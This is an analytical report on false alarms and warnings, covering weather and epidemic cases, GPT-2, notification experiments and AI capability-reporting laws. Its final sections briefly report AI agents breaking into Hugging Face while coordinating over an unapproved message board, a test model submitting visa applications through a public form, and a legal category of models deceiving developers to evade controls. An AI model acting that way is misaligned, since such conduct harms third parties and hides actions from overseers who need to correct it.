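Researchers can vary the false alarm ratio and measure the effect in a laboratory experiment, but not in a survey. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students play the manager of a road maintenance company. On each of 60 nights, the students decided whether to salt the roads for $1,000 or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. A computer advised them, and the experimenters varied how likely a freeze had to be before it recommended salt. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the results for 354 participants. In the last two columns, 1.00 means the advice had no influence, and higher numbers mean people followed it more.

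| Chance of a freeze at which the computer advised salt | False alarms | Freezes missed, out of 18 | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, advice with the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 (68%) | 0 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 (64%) | 2 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 (60%) | 6 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 (53%) | 11 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

With these costs, 20% is the right threshold. Raising it to 30% removed 11 false alarms but did not significantly change trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. At 40%, participants said they trusted the forecasts at least as much as at 20%, but they followed the advice less, probably because the advice was so often not to salt when a freeze was fairly likely. Telling people the probability helped more than any change of threshold. At the 20% threshold, it cut the average expected cost of a decision from $1,050 to $991, and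 the lowest possible was $920. But the experiment is a weak test of large improvements, because even the most cautious advice was wrong more than half the time.

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, compared probabilities and recommendations more fully. Participants played 100 rounds, and in each they either risked losing 100 tokens or paid for protection. The chance of a loss varied by round and averaged 50%. When protection cost 75 tokens, it was worth buying only if that chance was above 75%. The table shows how often participants made the better choice at that price.

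| Information given in each round | Paid for protection when they should | Took the risk when they should |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 77% |
| A recommendation | 62% | 86% |
| The probability | 88% | 81% |
| Both | 82% | 83% |

A recommendation without a probability worked well when it matched what people would have done anyway, but much less well when following it meant doing something unusual. Giving people both the recommendation and the probability captured most of the benefit of each. Every wrong forecast made people less willing to follow later advice to depart from their usual choice, and this effect was more than 50% larger when they saw only recommendations. Explaining how the recommendations were worked out was a poor substitute for giving the probability.

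Bolton and Katok suggest that people who lose faith in a forecast fall back on what they would do without one. For most rare dangers that means doing nothing, but an organisation that protects itself by default may stay protected. For example, false alarms can sway a hospital that meets before each security update to decide whether to install it, but not one whose computers install updates automatically. The games had small stakes and didn't reproduce the fear families feel in a real emergency, but the advantage of stating a probability appeared in both experiments, so it is one of the more reliable findings here.

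### Why the results differ

Different studies measured trust, stated intentions, sheltering and deaths. These are linked, but a false alarm can affect one without much affecting the next. In the surveys by Lim and colleagues, 44% of people said a false alarm would make them more critical of future warnings, yet 58% said it would make them more likely to listen and follow directions. Someone who checks the radar before going to the basement could give both answers. During a tornado, that check can use up the time the person needs to reach shelter, so an effect too small to notice in a survey of attitudes could still lead to deaths.

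The type of hazard matters too. A coastal household may get a hurricane evacuation order once in several years and then watch on television as the storm destroys a town 100 miles away, so it has good reason to regard the hurricane as a near miss. Most tornado warnings end with nothing to see, and people may conclude that there was never a tornado.

In experiments with hurricane scenarios, Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and their colleagues found that people who had escaped harm by luck often became less willing to protect themselves, because they took the escape as evidence of safety. When the description of the near miss stressed how close the disaster had come, people became more cautious. The way officials describe a false alarm may therefore affect later responses as much as the number of false alarms does.

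People's responses might also depend on whether they think earlier warnings were reasonable. When Trainor and colleagues asked respondents to define a false alarm, 41% described a justified warning that did not come true, and 35% described a warning without good cause, including mistaken spotters and outright lies. In that survey, the definition people gave did not predict whether they took action. The clearest case of unjustified alarms is only an anecdote, from Carnation, a town below a dam in Washington State. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, after repeated false alarms one resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else came.

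False alarms probably reduce protective action somewhat, most of all when people have only minutes to act and are given an instruction without an explanation. The evidence does not support the fable of the boy who cried wolf, in which people stop responding altogether after two or three false alarms. It also suggests that the steepest version of Roulston and Smith's model is far too pessimistic. In that version, only one person in 20 acts on warnings that are right more than half the time.

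### A weather service that chose fewer false alarms

Institutions can react to false alarms more strongly than the public does. In 2012 the US National Weather Service's tornado warnings changed abruptly. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, infer from the records that the service had begun to put more weight on avoiding false alarms. The false alarm ratio fell, but so did the service's other scores:

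| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes with a warning before they touched down | 70% (2011) | 50% (2016) |
| Tornadoes with no warning at all | 21% (2011) | 36% (2016) |
| Average notice, for tornadoes with a warning beforehand | 18.8 minutes (1986–2011) | 15.6 minutes (2012–2016) |

The mix of tornadoes was similar in both periods, so storms that were harder to detect cannot explain the decline. Forecasters could still recognise tornadoes as well as before, but they had started to demand more evidence before warning. Most of the extra misses were weak tornadoes, which seldom kill, so the loss of life was smaller than the percentages suggest.

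The change is hard to justify even if the cry-wolf effect is real. Simmons and Sutter, who found one of the largest effects, estimated that false alarms and lead time influence casualties about equally. They concluded that the service could not save lives by accepting shorter lead times to reduce false alarms, or the reverse. Lim and colleagues cite a study by Ripberger and others that found missed events also lower trust in the service. Lim and colleagues advise forecasters who are undecided about a tornado warning to issue it.

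### The swine flu programme of 1976

People who raise false alarms can also lose their jobs. In early 1976 a swine influenza virus infected more than 200 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. It seemed related to the virus behind the 1918 pandemic. David Sencer, the director of the CDC, recommended vaccinating the whole country, and on March 24 President Gerald Ford announced a programme to do so. Vaccination began on October 1 and reached more than 40 million people by mid-December, but the virus had not spread beyond the base. Meanwhile, doctors had reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, among the vaccinated. Later estimates put the increase at about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated. The government suspended the programme on December 16, and Sencer lost his post within two months.

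The warning was defensible. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the next administration in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), report that experts put the chance of a pandemic at 2% to 20%. Even a 2% chance was a good reason to make a vaccine against a disease that might kill hundreds of thousands of Americans. The error was to treat making the vaccine and giving it to everyone as one decision. If officials had stockpiled the doses and waited for a second outbreak, the false alarm would have cost money but paralysed nobody. Waiting was also risky, because influenza can spread across a country faster than nurses can vaccinate people, but by October there had been seven months without an outbreak.

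A lasting cry-wolf effect from the 1976 episode is hard to find. When a new swine flu virus appeared in 2009, American officials ordered a vaccine within weeks but waited to decide whether to use it. About a quarter of Americans eventually got the vaccine, a slightly larger share than in 1976. Flu vaccination had become much more common by then, so this does not prove that the public had forgotten the false alarm. But officials had evidently learned to separate the two decisions, which is a more useful response to a false alarm than warning less often.

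### Whether criticism over swine flu slowed WHO

WHO also raised a supposed false alarm in 2009, when it declared the new H1N1 flu virus a pandemic. Governments bought vaccine that many people never used, and in 2010 critics in the Council of Europe and the *British Medical Journal* accused WHO of exaggerating the danger or being too close to drug companies. In 2014, WHO took 148 days to declare an emergency over Ebola. The delay may suggest that Margaret Chan, who was director-general both times, had become afraid of raising another alarm.

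Kekulé hints that false alarms weaken later responses. He mentions the accusation of alarmism just after describing how calmly WHO's headquarters received the first reports from Guinea. But he offers no evidence that the accusation caused the calm reaction, and he gives other reasons for the delay. Chan, for instance, had been moving WHO away from practical disease control since 2006, three years before the swine flu pandemic.

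Two further facts count against the theory. When senior officials explained in June 2014 why they were holding back, they wrote about harming or offending the affected countries, not about WHO's credibility. This is only moderate evidence, because people rarely admit in an email that they fear looking foolish. The stronger evidence is that Chan declared an international emergency over polio on May 5, 2014, during the Ebola delay. She would not have done that if she had become afraid to declare emergencies in general, though this declaration was less likely to embarrass her because polio was a familiar disease with an eradication programme behind it. Criticism over swine flu may have contributed to the Ebola delay, but nobody has shown that it did.

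Criticism for acting late has not reliably made WHO declare emergencies early either, so blame for the last mistake is a poor predictor of its next decision. After harsh reviews of its response to Ebola in 2014, WHO declared early in 2026, but it waited 350 days in the outbreak that began in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018. That late declaration did not mean a late response, because WHO was already fighting the outbreak with an experimental vaccine.

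The 2009 swine flu warning was also less of a false alarm than its critics thought. A pandemic did occur, and although laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths when it ended, researchers later estimated that the virus killed roughly 150,000 to 575,000 people in its first year. WHO was right about the spread but too pessimistic about the severity, and much of the criticism came before anyone had a good estimate of the deaths.

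### GPT-2

AI's best-known alleged false alarm came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. The company withheld the full version because people might use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, and instead released a version less than a tenth the size. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Many researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model on November 5, 264 days after the announcement, reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then the restriction was much less effective, because two recent graduates had published their own copy in August.

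Tests by OpenAI's outside partners showed that people often found GPT-2's text credible and that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. No wave of misuse followed, even after the full release, so the delay cannot be the reason. Software for detecting the model's text may have discouraged a few people. More probably, propagandists in 2019 gained little from text that drifted off the subject after a page, when human writers were cheap to hire. OpenAI was right about what the model could do but overestimated how soon anyone would want to use it for harm. In 2024, with far better models available, the company reported shutting down five covert influence campaigns that had used them, though none had reached a large audience.

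People who distrust AI warnings often cite GPT-2, but nobody has measured whether that warning made anyone less likely to act on a later one. OpenAI did not become visibly less cautious. It offered its next model, GPT-3, only through an online service that it controlled, though this also helped it charge for access. The harm from the GPT-2 false alarm was relatively minor, since researchers waited nine months for the model and had a partial substitute after six.

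### When the ability is real but no harm follows

A warning about a dangerous ability usually claims both that the model has the ability and that someone will use it to cause harm. GPT-2 illustrates why these claims are worth assessing separately. If later tests show that the model never had the ability, the warning was a false alarm in the ordinary sense. If the model does have the ability but no harm follows, whether the warning was a false alarm depends on why there was no harm.

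| What happened | Claim about the ability | Claim about harm |
|---|---|---|
| The model turns out to lack the ability | False alarm | False alarm |
| Attackers try, and protection stops them | Hit | Hit |
| Nobody tries, although many targets stay unprotected | Hit | False alarm for the period stated |
| Nobody tries, and most targets are protected | Hit | Undecided |

Unprotected targets are the best evidence of whether a warning was a false alarm, because they show what happens without the protective action. Even with this evidence, the warning about Claude Mythos Preview is hard to judge. Outside testers confirmed the model's hacking ability, so that part of the warning was correct. Attackers have made little visible use of the flaws that Anthropic's models found, and patching cannot explain this, because most of the flaws reported to open-source maintainers were still unpatched in November.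 But attackers did not know about most of those flaws, and for the first two months they could not use a model of that class at all. A better test will come once anyone can download a model with similar abilities. If unpatched systems are still safe a year later, the fear of attacks was exaggerated.

Some warnings also prompt people to prevent the event. In September 2014 the CDC projected up to 1.4 million Ebola cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by January 2015 unless behaviour or the response changed. By mid-2015 WHO had registered about 27,500 cases in the whole epidemic. Kekulé predicted at the time that cases would fall because people would learn to avoid contact with the sick and the dead. Behaviour or the response did change, so the CDC's projection was not exactly wrong, but it left out the most likely course of events. Governments that relied on it planned treatment centres that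 opened after the epidemic had subsided. An AI developer that warns of what will happen "if nobody acts" should therefore also estimate what will happen if people respond as they usually do.

Besides naming the event and an end date, whoever issues a warning can give separate probabilities for the ability and the harm. A single 10% warning is then not an error if no harm follows, but ten such warnings a year for a decade with no harm would be. The warner can also explain a false alarm afterwards. Trainor and colleagues point out that the National Weather Service has no regular way of telling the public that a tornado warning was a false alarm, or why, so people have to guess whether the forecasters had good reason to worry. A developer whose warning did not come true could publish what it had seen, what it got wrong and what it would do differently, which would at least let a hospital distinguish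 an unlucky forecast from a careless one.

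## How a warning becomes protective action

A hospital that trusts whoever issued a warning still has to notice it, understand it and find something useful to do. *The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) describes the steps between a warning and protective action, drawing on research into how people respond to floods, hurricanes, volcanic eruptions and chemical accidents.

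### From the first sign to a decision

Suppose a chemical plant leaks toxic gas towards a town. A resident may smell the gas, see the neighbours packing their car or get a text message from the fire service. Lindell and Perry call these environmental cues, social cues and warnings. Some hazards, such as radiation, give no environmental cues, so people depend on warnings and on each other. Nearly everyone outside an AI developer depends on the same two sources to learn about its models' dangerous capabilities.

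A warning has to reach people (exposure), get their attention and make sense to them (comprehension), and any of these steps can fail. Mountains block the official weather radio signal on parts of the Oregon coast, and someone who hears a warning about "millirems" of radiation may not know whether the dose is dangerous.

People then form views about three things. One is the threat, meaning how likely it is and what it would do to them personally. Another is the protective actions open to them, including whether these would work and how much money, time and effort they would take. The third is the other parties involved, such as the fire service and the plant's owner: whether they know what they are talking about, whether they are honest and whose job it is to protect the town. With these views in mind, the resident works through five questions:

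1. Is the danger real?
2. Do I need to protect myself?
3. What could I do?
4. Which of these is best?
5. Do I have to do it now?

Someone who has decided to leave may still lack a car or a safe place to go, and families seldom leave until they are together or have agreed where to meet. Few people go through every step in order. If the source of a warning is credible or powerful enough, people may leave at once without being told why. Few AI developers have that much authority over a hospital, so their warnings need to include answers to the questions its staff would ask.

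### Why unclear warnings cost time

People who cannot answer one of the five questions look for more information. They work out what they need to know, who might know it and whether it can wait, then return to the question. Lindell and Perry warn that this cycle can repeat until it is too late to act. Mileti and Peek note that people call relatives and turn on the television, and may wait for a second, third or fourth official warning. Checking is sensible, and people who confirm a warning may be more likely to follow it, but checking leaves them less time to act.

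Suppose a water utility has ten days before an attack becomes possible and needs six of them to protect itself. A vague notice leaves it with three questions that its regulator must answer before work can start, and each answer takes two days. If the utility asks them one after another, it finishes on day 12, two days late. If it asks all three at once, it finishes on day 8. If the notice had answered the questions, the utility would have finished on day 6.

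More lead time does not fully solve this, because people spend longer searching for information when they think they have time. They are slowest to act when there is no deadline. Lindell and Perry give the example of a 67% chance of a damaging earthquake within 30 years, which gives a household no reason to bolt down its water heater this month. A statement that AI models will "soon" be able to attack power grids likewise gives no reason to act by a particular date.

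Panic is rare, but officials sometimes keep warnings vague because they fear it. According to Mileti and Peek, people panic only in special conditions, such as in a closed room with an obvious, immediate danger of death and an exit that not everyone can reach in time. Lindell and Perry attribute most poor responses to inadequate information. An official who withholds details to keep people calm is therefore guarding against an unlikely reaction, and leaves people with more to find out for themselves.

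Unclear warnings can also lead more people to act than officials intend. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, more than ten times as many people evacuated as officials had advised to leave. Of those who left, 83% gave confusing and conflicting information as a reason. Leaving is a reasonable precaution, rather than panic, when officials contradict each other about radiation.

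### What moves people to act

Warnings often focus on how bad the danger is. People who expect a hazard to affect them personally are usually more likely to evacuate, but several studies of longer-term precautions found no such link. Lindell and Perry point out that a person's attitude to a protective action predicts their behaviour better than their attitude to the hazard does. For example, someone who is terrified of earthquakes may still not bolt down their water heater if they believe it is pointless.

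*Risk Communication Emergency Response Preparedness* (Heath, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reports four telephone surveys, each of 400 residents of a town with petrochemical plants, conducted in 1995, 1998, 2002 and 2012. By 2012, residents' views of the protective actions and the social norms around them predicted whether they intended to shelter indoors during a chemical release, but their views of the threat did not. Their opinion of Wally Wise Guy, the town's cartoon turtle mascot who told people to go inside, also correlated with their intention to shelter.

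Information about the threat may still matter. People who live beside chemical plants already know that chemicals can be dangerous, so telling them again probably changes little, but hospital staff who have never heard of AI-assisted attacks may need to learn about the threat first. The surveys also measured intentions rather than actions, and people who intend to shelter might still go outside to look for their children.

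Experiments can test the wording more directly. In *Tornado Warning Guidance and Graphics*, Sutton, Fischer and Wood showed 273 students versions of an automated tornado warning for Twitter. The standard version gave the location and possible damage but no advice. Other versions added instructions to the text, the picture or both. With instructions, students understood the warning better and felt more able to decide what to do. They were also more confident that they could carry out the advice and that it would keep them safe. Because the students faced no real tornado, the experiment could not measure how many would have taken shelter.

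Mileti and Peek and the National Academies both say that a warning should cover the hazard, the location, what to do, the time available and the source. Even warnings that give advice often leave gaps. For example, notices about contaminated water commonly tell people to boil their drinking water, but not whether to boil water for ice, brushing their teeth or washing vegetables. Mileti and Peek also advise officials to say who is safe, and why. Otherwise, after a warning about a piece of software, a hospital that does not use it could spend a week looking for it.

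### Whether organisations respond like households

The main objection to using the model for AI is that it comes from studies of households. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Risk Perception and Communication* describes it that way. One parent can hear a warning, decide to leave and drive the car, but at a utility these steps may be split among a receptionist who opens the message, a manager who decides what to do, and an engineer who has to do the work without having seen the message or the reasons.

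*Exploring the Relationship between Hazard Adjustments and Risk Managers in Organizations* (Sadiq and Graham, 2016) uses a 2006 survey of 227 companies, public bodies and charities in and around Memphis, Tennessee. Organisations with a designated risk manager had taken more precautions against disasters. So had those that worried more about disasters, but this link was small. The survey cannot establish that hiring a risk manager causes an organisation to prepare, because careful organisations may be more likely to hire one.

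Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers told website owners about security or privacy problems and tracked whether they fixed them. Many of the owners were companies, though some were individuals. *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (Maass, Clement and Hollick, 2021) studied 1,359 operators of German websites that were exposing private information by mistake. The table shows how many fixed everything within a month.

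| | Email | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| Message described the problem | 39% | 64% |
| Message also described possible attacks | 40% | 52% |

Only 4% of operators who received no message fixed the problem. Much of the letters' advantage seems to have come from operators being more likely to notice them, because the gap between letters and emails was much smaller among operators who clearly had read the message than in the full sample. Of the operators who replied or used an online checking tool, 90% of those sent letters and 85% of those sent emails fixed the problem. These were the keenest recipients, so both percentages are too high for operators in general.

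Describing possible attacks did not help, and among operators notified by letter it seems to have led to fewer fixes. The drop came from the most common and least alarming problem, a page that revealed technical details of the server. Operators who looked up this problem may have found websites calling it harmless. For the more serious problems, operators who received attack descriptions fixed slightly more, but the groups were too small to be sure that the descriptions helped.

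The consequences for the recipient may matter more. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with 4,594 website owners who had left out a legally required privacy setting. After the first message, about 30% of owners fixed the problem if the message described it as harmful to visitors' privacy, 43% if it mentioned a breach of data protection law, and 50% if it also mentioned fines. By the end of the study, 76% of those who received letters from a university law group about fines had complied, compared with 34% of those who received emails from computer scientists about privacy.

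In *I believe it's incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam*, Hennig, Veit and colleagues (2026) had a university, a hosting company or the government's cyber emergency team notify 581 owners of hacked German websites. Some notices mentioned technical consequences or damage to the site's reputation. Neither the sender nor the wording made a significant difference, and 58% of the websites were still compromised after eight weeks and two notices. Many of the owners the researchers later reached by phone had overlooked the email or taken it for spam.

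The two results are compatible if fixes depend on a believable legal penalty. Hennig and colleagues considered mentioning fines but found too little basis in German law. If this explanation is right, the US cybersecurity agency CISA should get more fixes from its order to federal agencies than from advice to hospitals.

The table applies the model to three kinds of organisation. The last column gives the state of the evidence for organisations.

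| Stage | Water utility | Software maintainer | Ministry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure and attention | The notice reaches the engineer on duty | The report stands out among dozens of others | An official passes the notice to the minister | Good for website owners |
| Comprehension | Staff can tell whether they use the affected equipment | The maintainer can reproduce the flaw | Officials agree on what "likely" means | Historical cases for ministries; otherwise thin |
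| View of the threat | Managers believe an attack could stop the water supply | The maintainer agrees that the flaw is serious | The minister sees it as the ministry's problem | Mixed |
| View of the action | Running the pumps by hand would work | The fix will not break other programs | An order or a grant would make a difference | Mostly analogy |
| View of the adviser | The utility trusts the agency | The maintainer trusts whoever found the flaw | The minister trusts the developer's motives | Conflicting |
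| Decision | A manager approves the disruption | The maintainer puts the fix ahead of other work | The minister accepts the political cost | Historical cases for ministries; otherwise analogy |
| Carrying it out | There are enough staff for manual operation | Someone has time to write and test the fix | The ministry has the money and legal powers | Good |

Evidence for the last stage includes the outbreak records, in which responders lacked fuel and money, and the software flaws that open-source maintainers had not fixed months after Project Glasswing began. Better wording helps least at this stage.

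If 80% of the organisations that reached each of the seven stages got through it, only 21% would act. Getting everyone through one stage would raise that to 26%. But if only 30% noticed the warning at the first stage, 8% would act, and raising that 30% to 80% would bring the total back to 21%. An agency should therefore find out where most recipients drop out, which for website owners is often the inbox, before it rewrites its warnings.

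*Make notifications great again*, an experiment with operators of internet name servers, notes that warnings can fail because nobody can find the right recipient, or because the recipient distrusts, overlooks or misunderstands them. Warnings are also harder to act on when there are many of them. Open-source maintainers receive far more reports of problems than they can fix, so they would gain more from a short list of what to fix first than from more information. Mileti and Peek's claim that the public rarely gets too much information in an emergency fits a town facing one flood better than it fits maintainers.

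### What ministries do with warnings

Research on intelligence and foreign policy fills some of the gaps for ministries. Even professionals can misunderstand a warning. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the senior analysts, had meant odds of about 65 to 35, but a State Department official took the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, as he recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

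An unclear warning can also lead to the wrong protective action. On November 27, 1941, officials in Washington told Walter Short, the army's commander in Hawaii, that Japan might attack at any moment. They left the choice of measures to him. Short thought the main danger was sabotage, so he had aircraft parked close together, where soldiers could guard them. He reported that he had alerted his command against sabotage. Officials in Washington could have discovered the misunderstanding by reading his reply carefully, but nobody corrected him. When Japan attacked ten days after the warning, the closely parked planes were easy targets for its bombers.

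Other warnings fail when leaders have to decide what to do. Richard Betts, in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), argues that the crucial mistakes in the best-known intelligence failures came most often from the leaders who received the analysis. One reason, according to Alexander George and Jane Holl in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (1997), is that a leader who accepts a warning then has to make a difficult choice. Leaders can postpone that choice by asking for another assessment. Similarly, Lee County waited overnight for a better forecast before Hurricane Ian.

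These cases are mostly famous failures, so they are weak evidence of how often governments respond well. But George and Holl's explanation suggests that a minister will accept a warning more readily if it comes with an easy first step, such as finding out which hospitals use the affected software.

### Rewriting a vague notice

One warning shows how hard it is to address several audiences at once. On December 2, 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director warned that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies added that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged those responsible for the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to encryption that can withstand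 quantum computers.

*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had broken modern encryption but still wanted businesses to adopt new encryption methods quickly. These two statements are consistent, because work that takes years may have to start long before the danger arrives. But someone at a hospital who heard both on the news would have had to work that out for themselves.

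Other parts of the response were more useful. The NSA told operators to list where their systems depend on encryption and to prepare upgrades (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Urge Post-Quantum Shift as AI Advances Affect Cryptography*, 2026). British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies also called for a faster switch, so anyone comparing these sources would have found that they agreed (Kovacs, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2026). The internet company Cloudflare set itself a target of 2027 (The Rundown AI, *Big Tech urges faster encryption upgrades after AI discoveries*, 2026).

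An invented notice to water utilities is easier to take apart:

> Recent AI models show significantly improved cyber capabilities. Operators of critical infrastructure should remain vigilant and review their security posture.

A utility manager cannot tell from this whether the utility is exposed, what to do or when to have done it. A usable version could read as follows, with an equally invented product:

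> The national cybersecurity agency issued this warning on Monday, March 1, after repeating an AI developer's tests. To check that it is genuine, call the number on the agency's website. A new AI model can take over Tarn 4 pump controllers through the internet. Someone with a similar model could shut off your customers' water. You are exposed if you have a Tarn 4 connected to the internet and running software older than version 8. If you do not, you don't need to do anything. Disconnect the controller from the internet by 5 p.m. on Friday, March 5, and run the pumps on site. Install version 8, which fixes the problem, by Wednesday, March 31. You can then reconnect. If you do not have enough staff, call us and we will send an engineer. We are certain that the model can take over these controllers, but we know of no attacks so far. If nobody acts, we expect attackers to hit about one exposed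 utility in 50 by June 30, but it could be as few as one in 500 or as many as one in 10. We will send an update on Monday, March 8, even if nothing has changed.

The notice gives firm instructions and openly states what the agency does not know. Mileti and Peek recommend this combination, and suggest stating even the uncertainty with confidence. The 2% probability applies to a single exposed utility, so a manager can compare it with the utility's own cost-loss ratio. A 10% chance of an attack on a utility somewhere in the country would help the manager much less.

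The warning includes a phone number because recipients will check anyway. Maass, Clement and Hollick left their number off their letters, and nine recipients still reached them by phone, one through the university's switchboard. The agency could also offer a tool that utilities can use to check whether their controllers are exposed. In the experiment on privacy settings, almost half of the owners who received a message used such a tool, and those who fixed the problem typically did so about two hours after their first check. Motivated owners were more likely to use the tool, so many of them might have fixed the problem without it.

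The notice describes what an attacker could do and why disconnecting helps, but leaves out how the attack works. The website experiments suggest that this omission does little to reduce fixes, since describing attacks did not clearly increase them. Naming the controller is riskier because it shows attackers where to look. The agency could first contact the utilities it knows to be exposed, by phone or letter as well as email, and publish the notice after the Friday deadline. Utilities missing from its list would then hear several days late, so this plan is good only if the list is nearly complete.

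Before sending a warning, the agency could show the draft to five or six utility managers and ask each whether their utility is exposed and what it has to do by Friday. Kent learned only after the estimate had gone out how differently his colleagues read "serious possibility".

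## Who must report a dangerous capability, and to whom

An agency can warn a water utility about an AI model only if someone tells the agency what the model can do. Usually only the developer can do this, because it runs the tests and keeps the results. Governments must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing a serious outbreak. None of the main American or European rules sets so short a deadline for reporting a dangerous AI capability that has not yet led to harm.

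### Incidents and capabilities

An incident report describes something that has happened, such as a model breaking into another company's computers, as in the Hugging Face break-in. A capability report describes something a model could do but, as far as anyone knows, hasn't done. For example, browser makers needed to hear about Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability before any incident occurred.

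Lawmakers have mostly chosen to require incident reports, which are easier to enforce than capability reports. An incident has a date, and often a victim who can contradict a company that keeps quiet. Specialists have to judge from test results whether a model has a dangerous capability, and its developer may not know. But an incident report can't warn the first victim. A report that one hospital was hacked can still protect the next, whereas a report that an engineered virus is spreading comes too late for many people.

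### What the rules required at the end of 2026

| Rule | What developers report | To whom | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Covers a capability with no incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents; summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent; summaries every three months | $1 million per violation | Partly, in the summaries |
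| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027 | The same | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent; summaries every three months | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Partly, in the summaries |
| EU AI Act | Models with "systemic risk"; serious incidents | European Commission | Two weeks for models; "without undue delay" for incidents | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Partly: the model, but not each ability |
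| EU code of practice (voluntary) | A risk report on each such model; serious incidents | The Commission's AI Office | Before the model goes on the market; 2 to 15 days for incidents | None of its own | Yes, for models going on the market |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Findings of internal teams and outside auditors | A committee of the company's own board | None | None | Possibly, but only within the company |

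In both California and New York, urgent reports go to the authority appropriate to the case, such as the police. Brookings gives California's deadlines, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* contrasts California's 15-day deadline with New York's 72-hour one.

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and California uses the same list:

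- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning that one event kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

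Only the last of these can apply before anyone has suffered serious harm. The list of incidents therefore does not fit well with one of the reasons lawmakers in both states gave for reporting, which was to deal with new capabilities. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the finding that reports let the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge".

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how narrow the list is. No deaths or injuries are known, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents' conduct counted as deceiving their developer. The agents used a message board that OpenAI had not approved, but a lawyer could argue that hidden contact between agents is not deception. The EU's code is clearer. It requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, within five days, even if nobody is injured. It is less certain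 that this rule applies to a model not yet on the market.

Both states' laws also apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. A developer would not have to report an incident involving a smaller model, however capable it was.

### How far the rules reach capabilities

The closest thing to a capability report in state law is the summary of risks from a developer's internal use of its models. Under the California section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, large developers submit these summaries confidentially. They are normally due every three months, but Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 42 days after its staff started using it. If summaries are due every 91 days, and staff are equally likely to start using a model at any point in between, a summary has a 46% chance of being due within 42 days, so the state would more often than not have learned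 of the model from the news.

Both states also require developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. That summary gives hospitals no time to prepare if the danger begins at release.

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" or the developer knows that it will. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, so the notice can come before training ends. Officials learn from the notice that a powerful model is coming, but not whether it can attack a power grid. The code of practice fills part of that gap, because companies that sign it give the AI Office their evaluation results before they put a model on the market. But signing is optional, and Meta declined in 2025. Companies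 can also leave a model out of these reports for months while they use it only internally.

The White House Accord leaves the government out of the reporting chain. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors that receives reports from all of these. President Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal duty. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies set dates in January for board reviews. A director who learns of a dangerous capability can make the company act, which may be the quickest protection available, but the Accord does not require the director to tell anyone outside the company.

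Federal officials have two other sources of information. Under the executive order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government early access to a model, which could reveal a dangerous capability before release. In October, the White House's AI task force announced that all AI companies must disclose and remedy security incidents, but it specified no penalty for companies that fail to report. The announcement followed Anthropic's disclosure that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and 19 in August (Aydogan 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Anthropic told the State Department on October 8, more than four months after the first application. It is unclear when Anthropic first noticed the applications.

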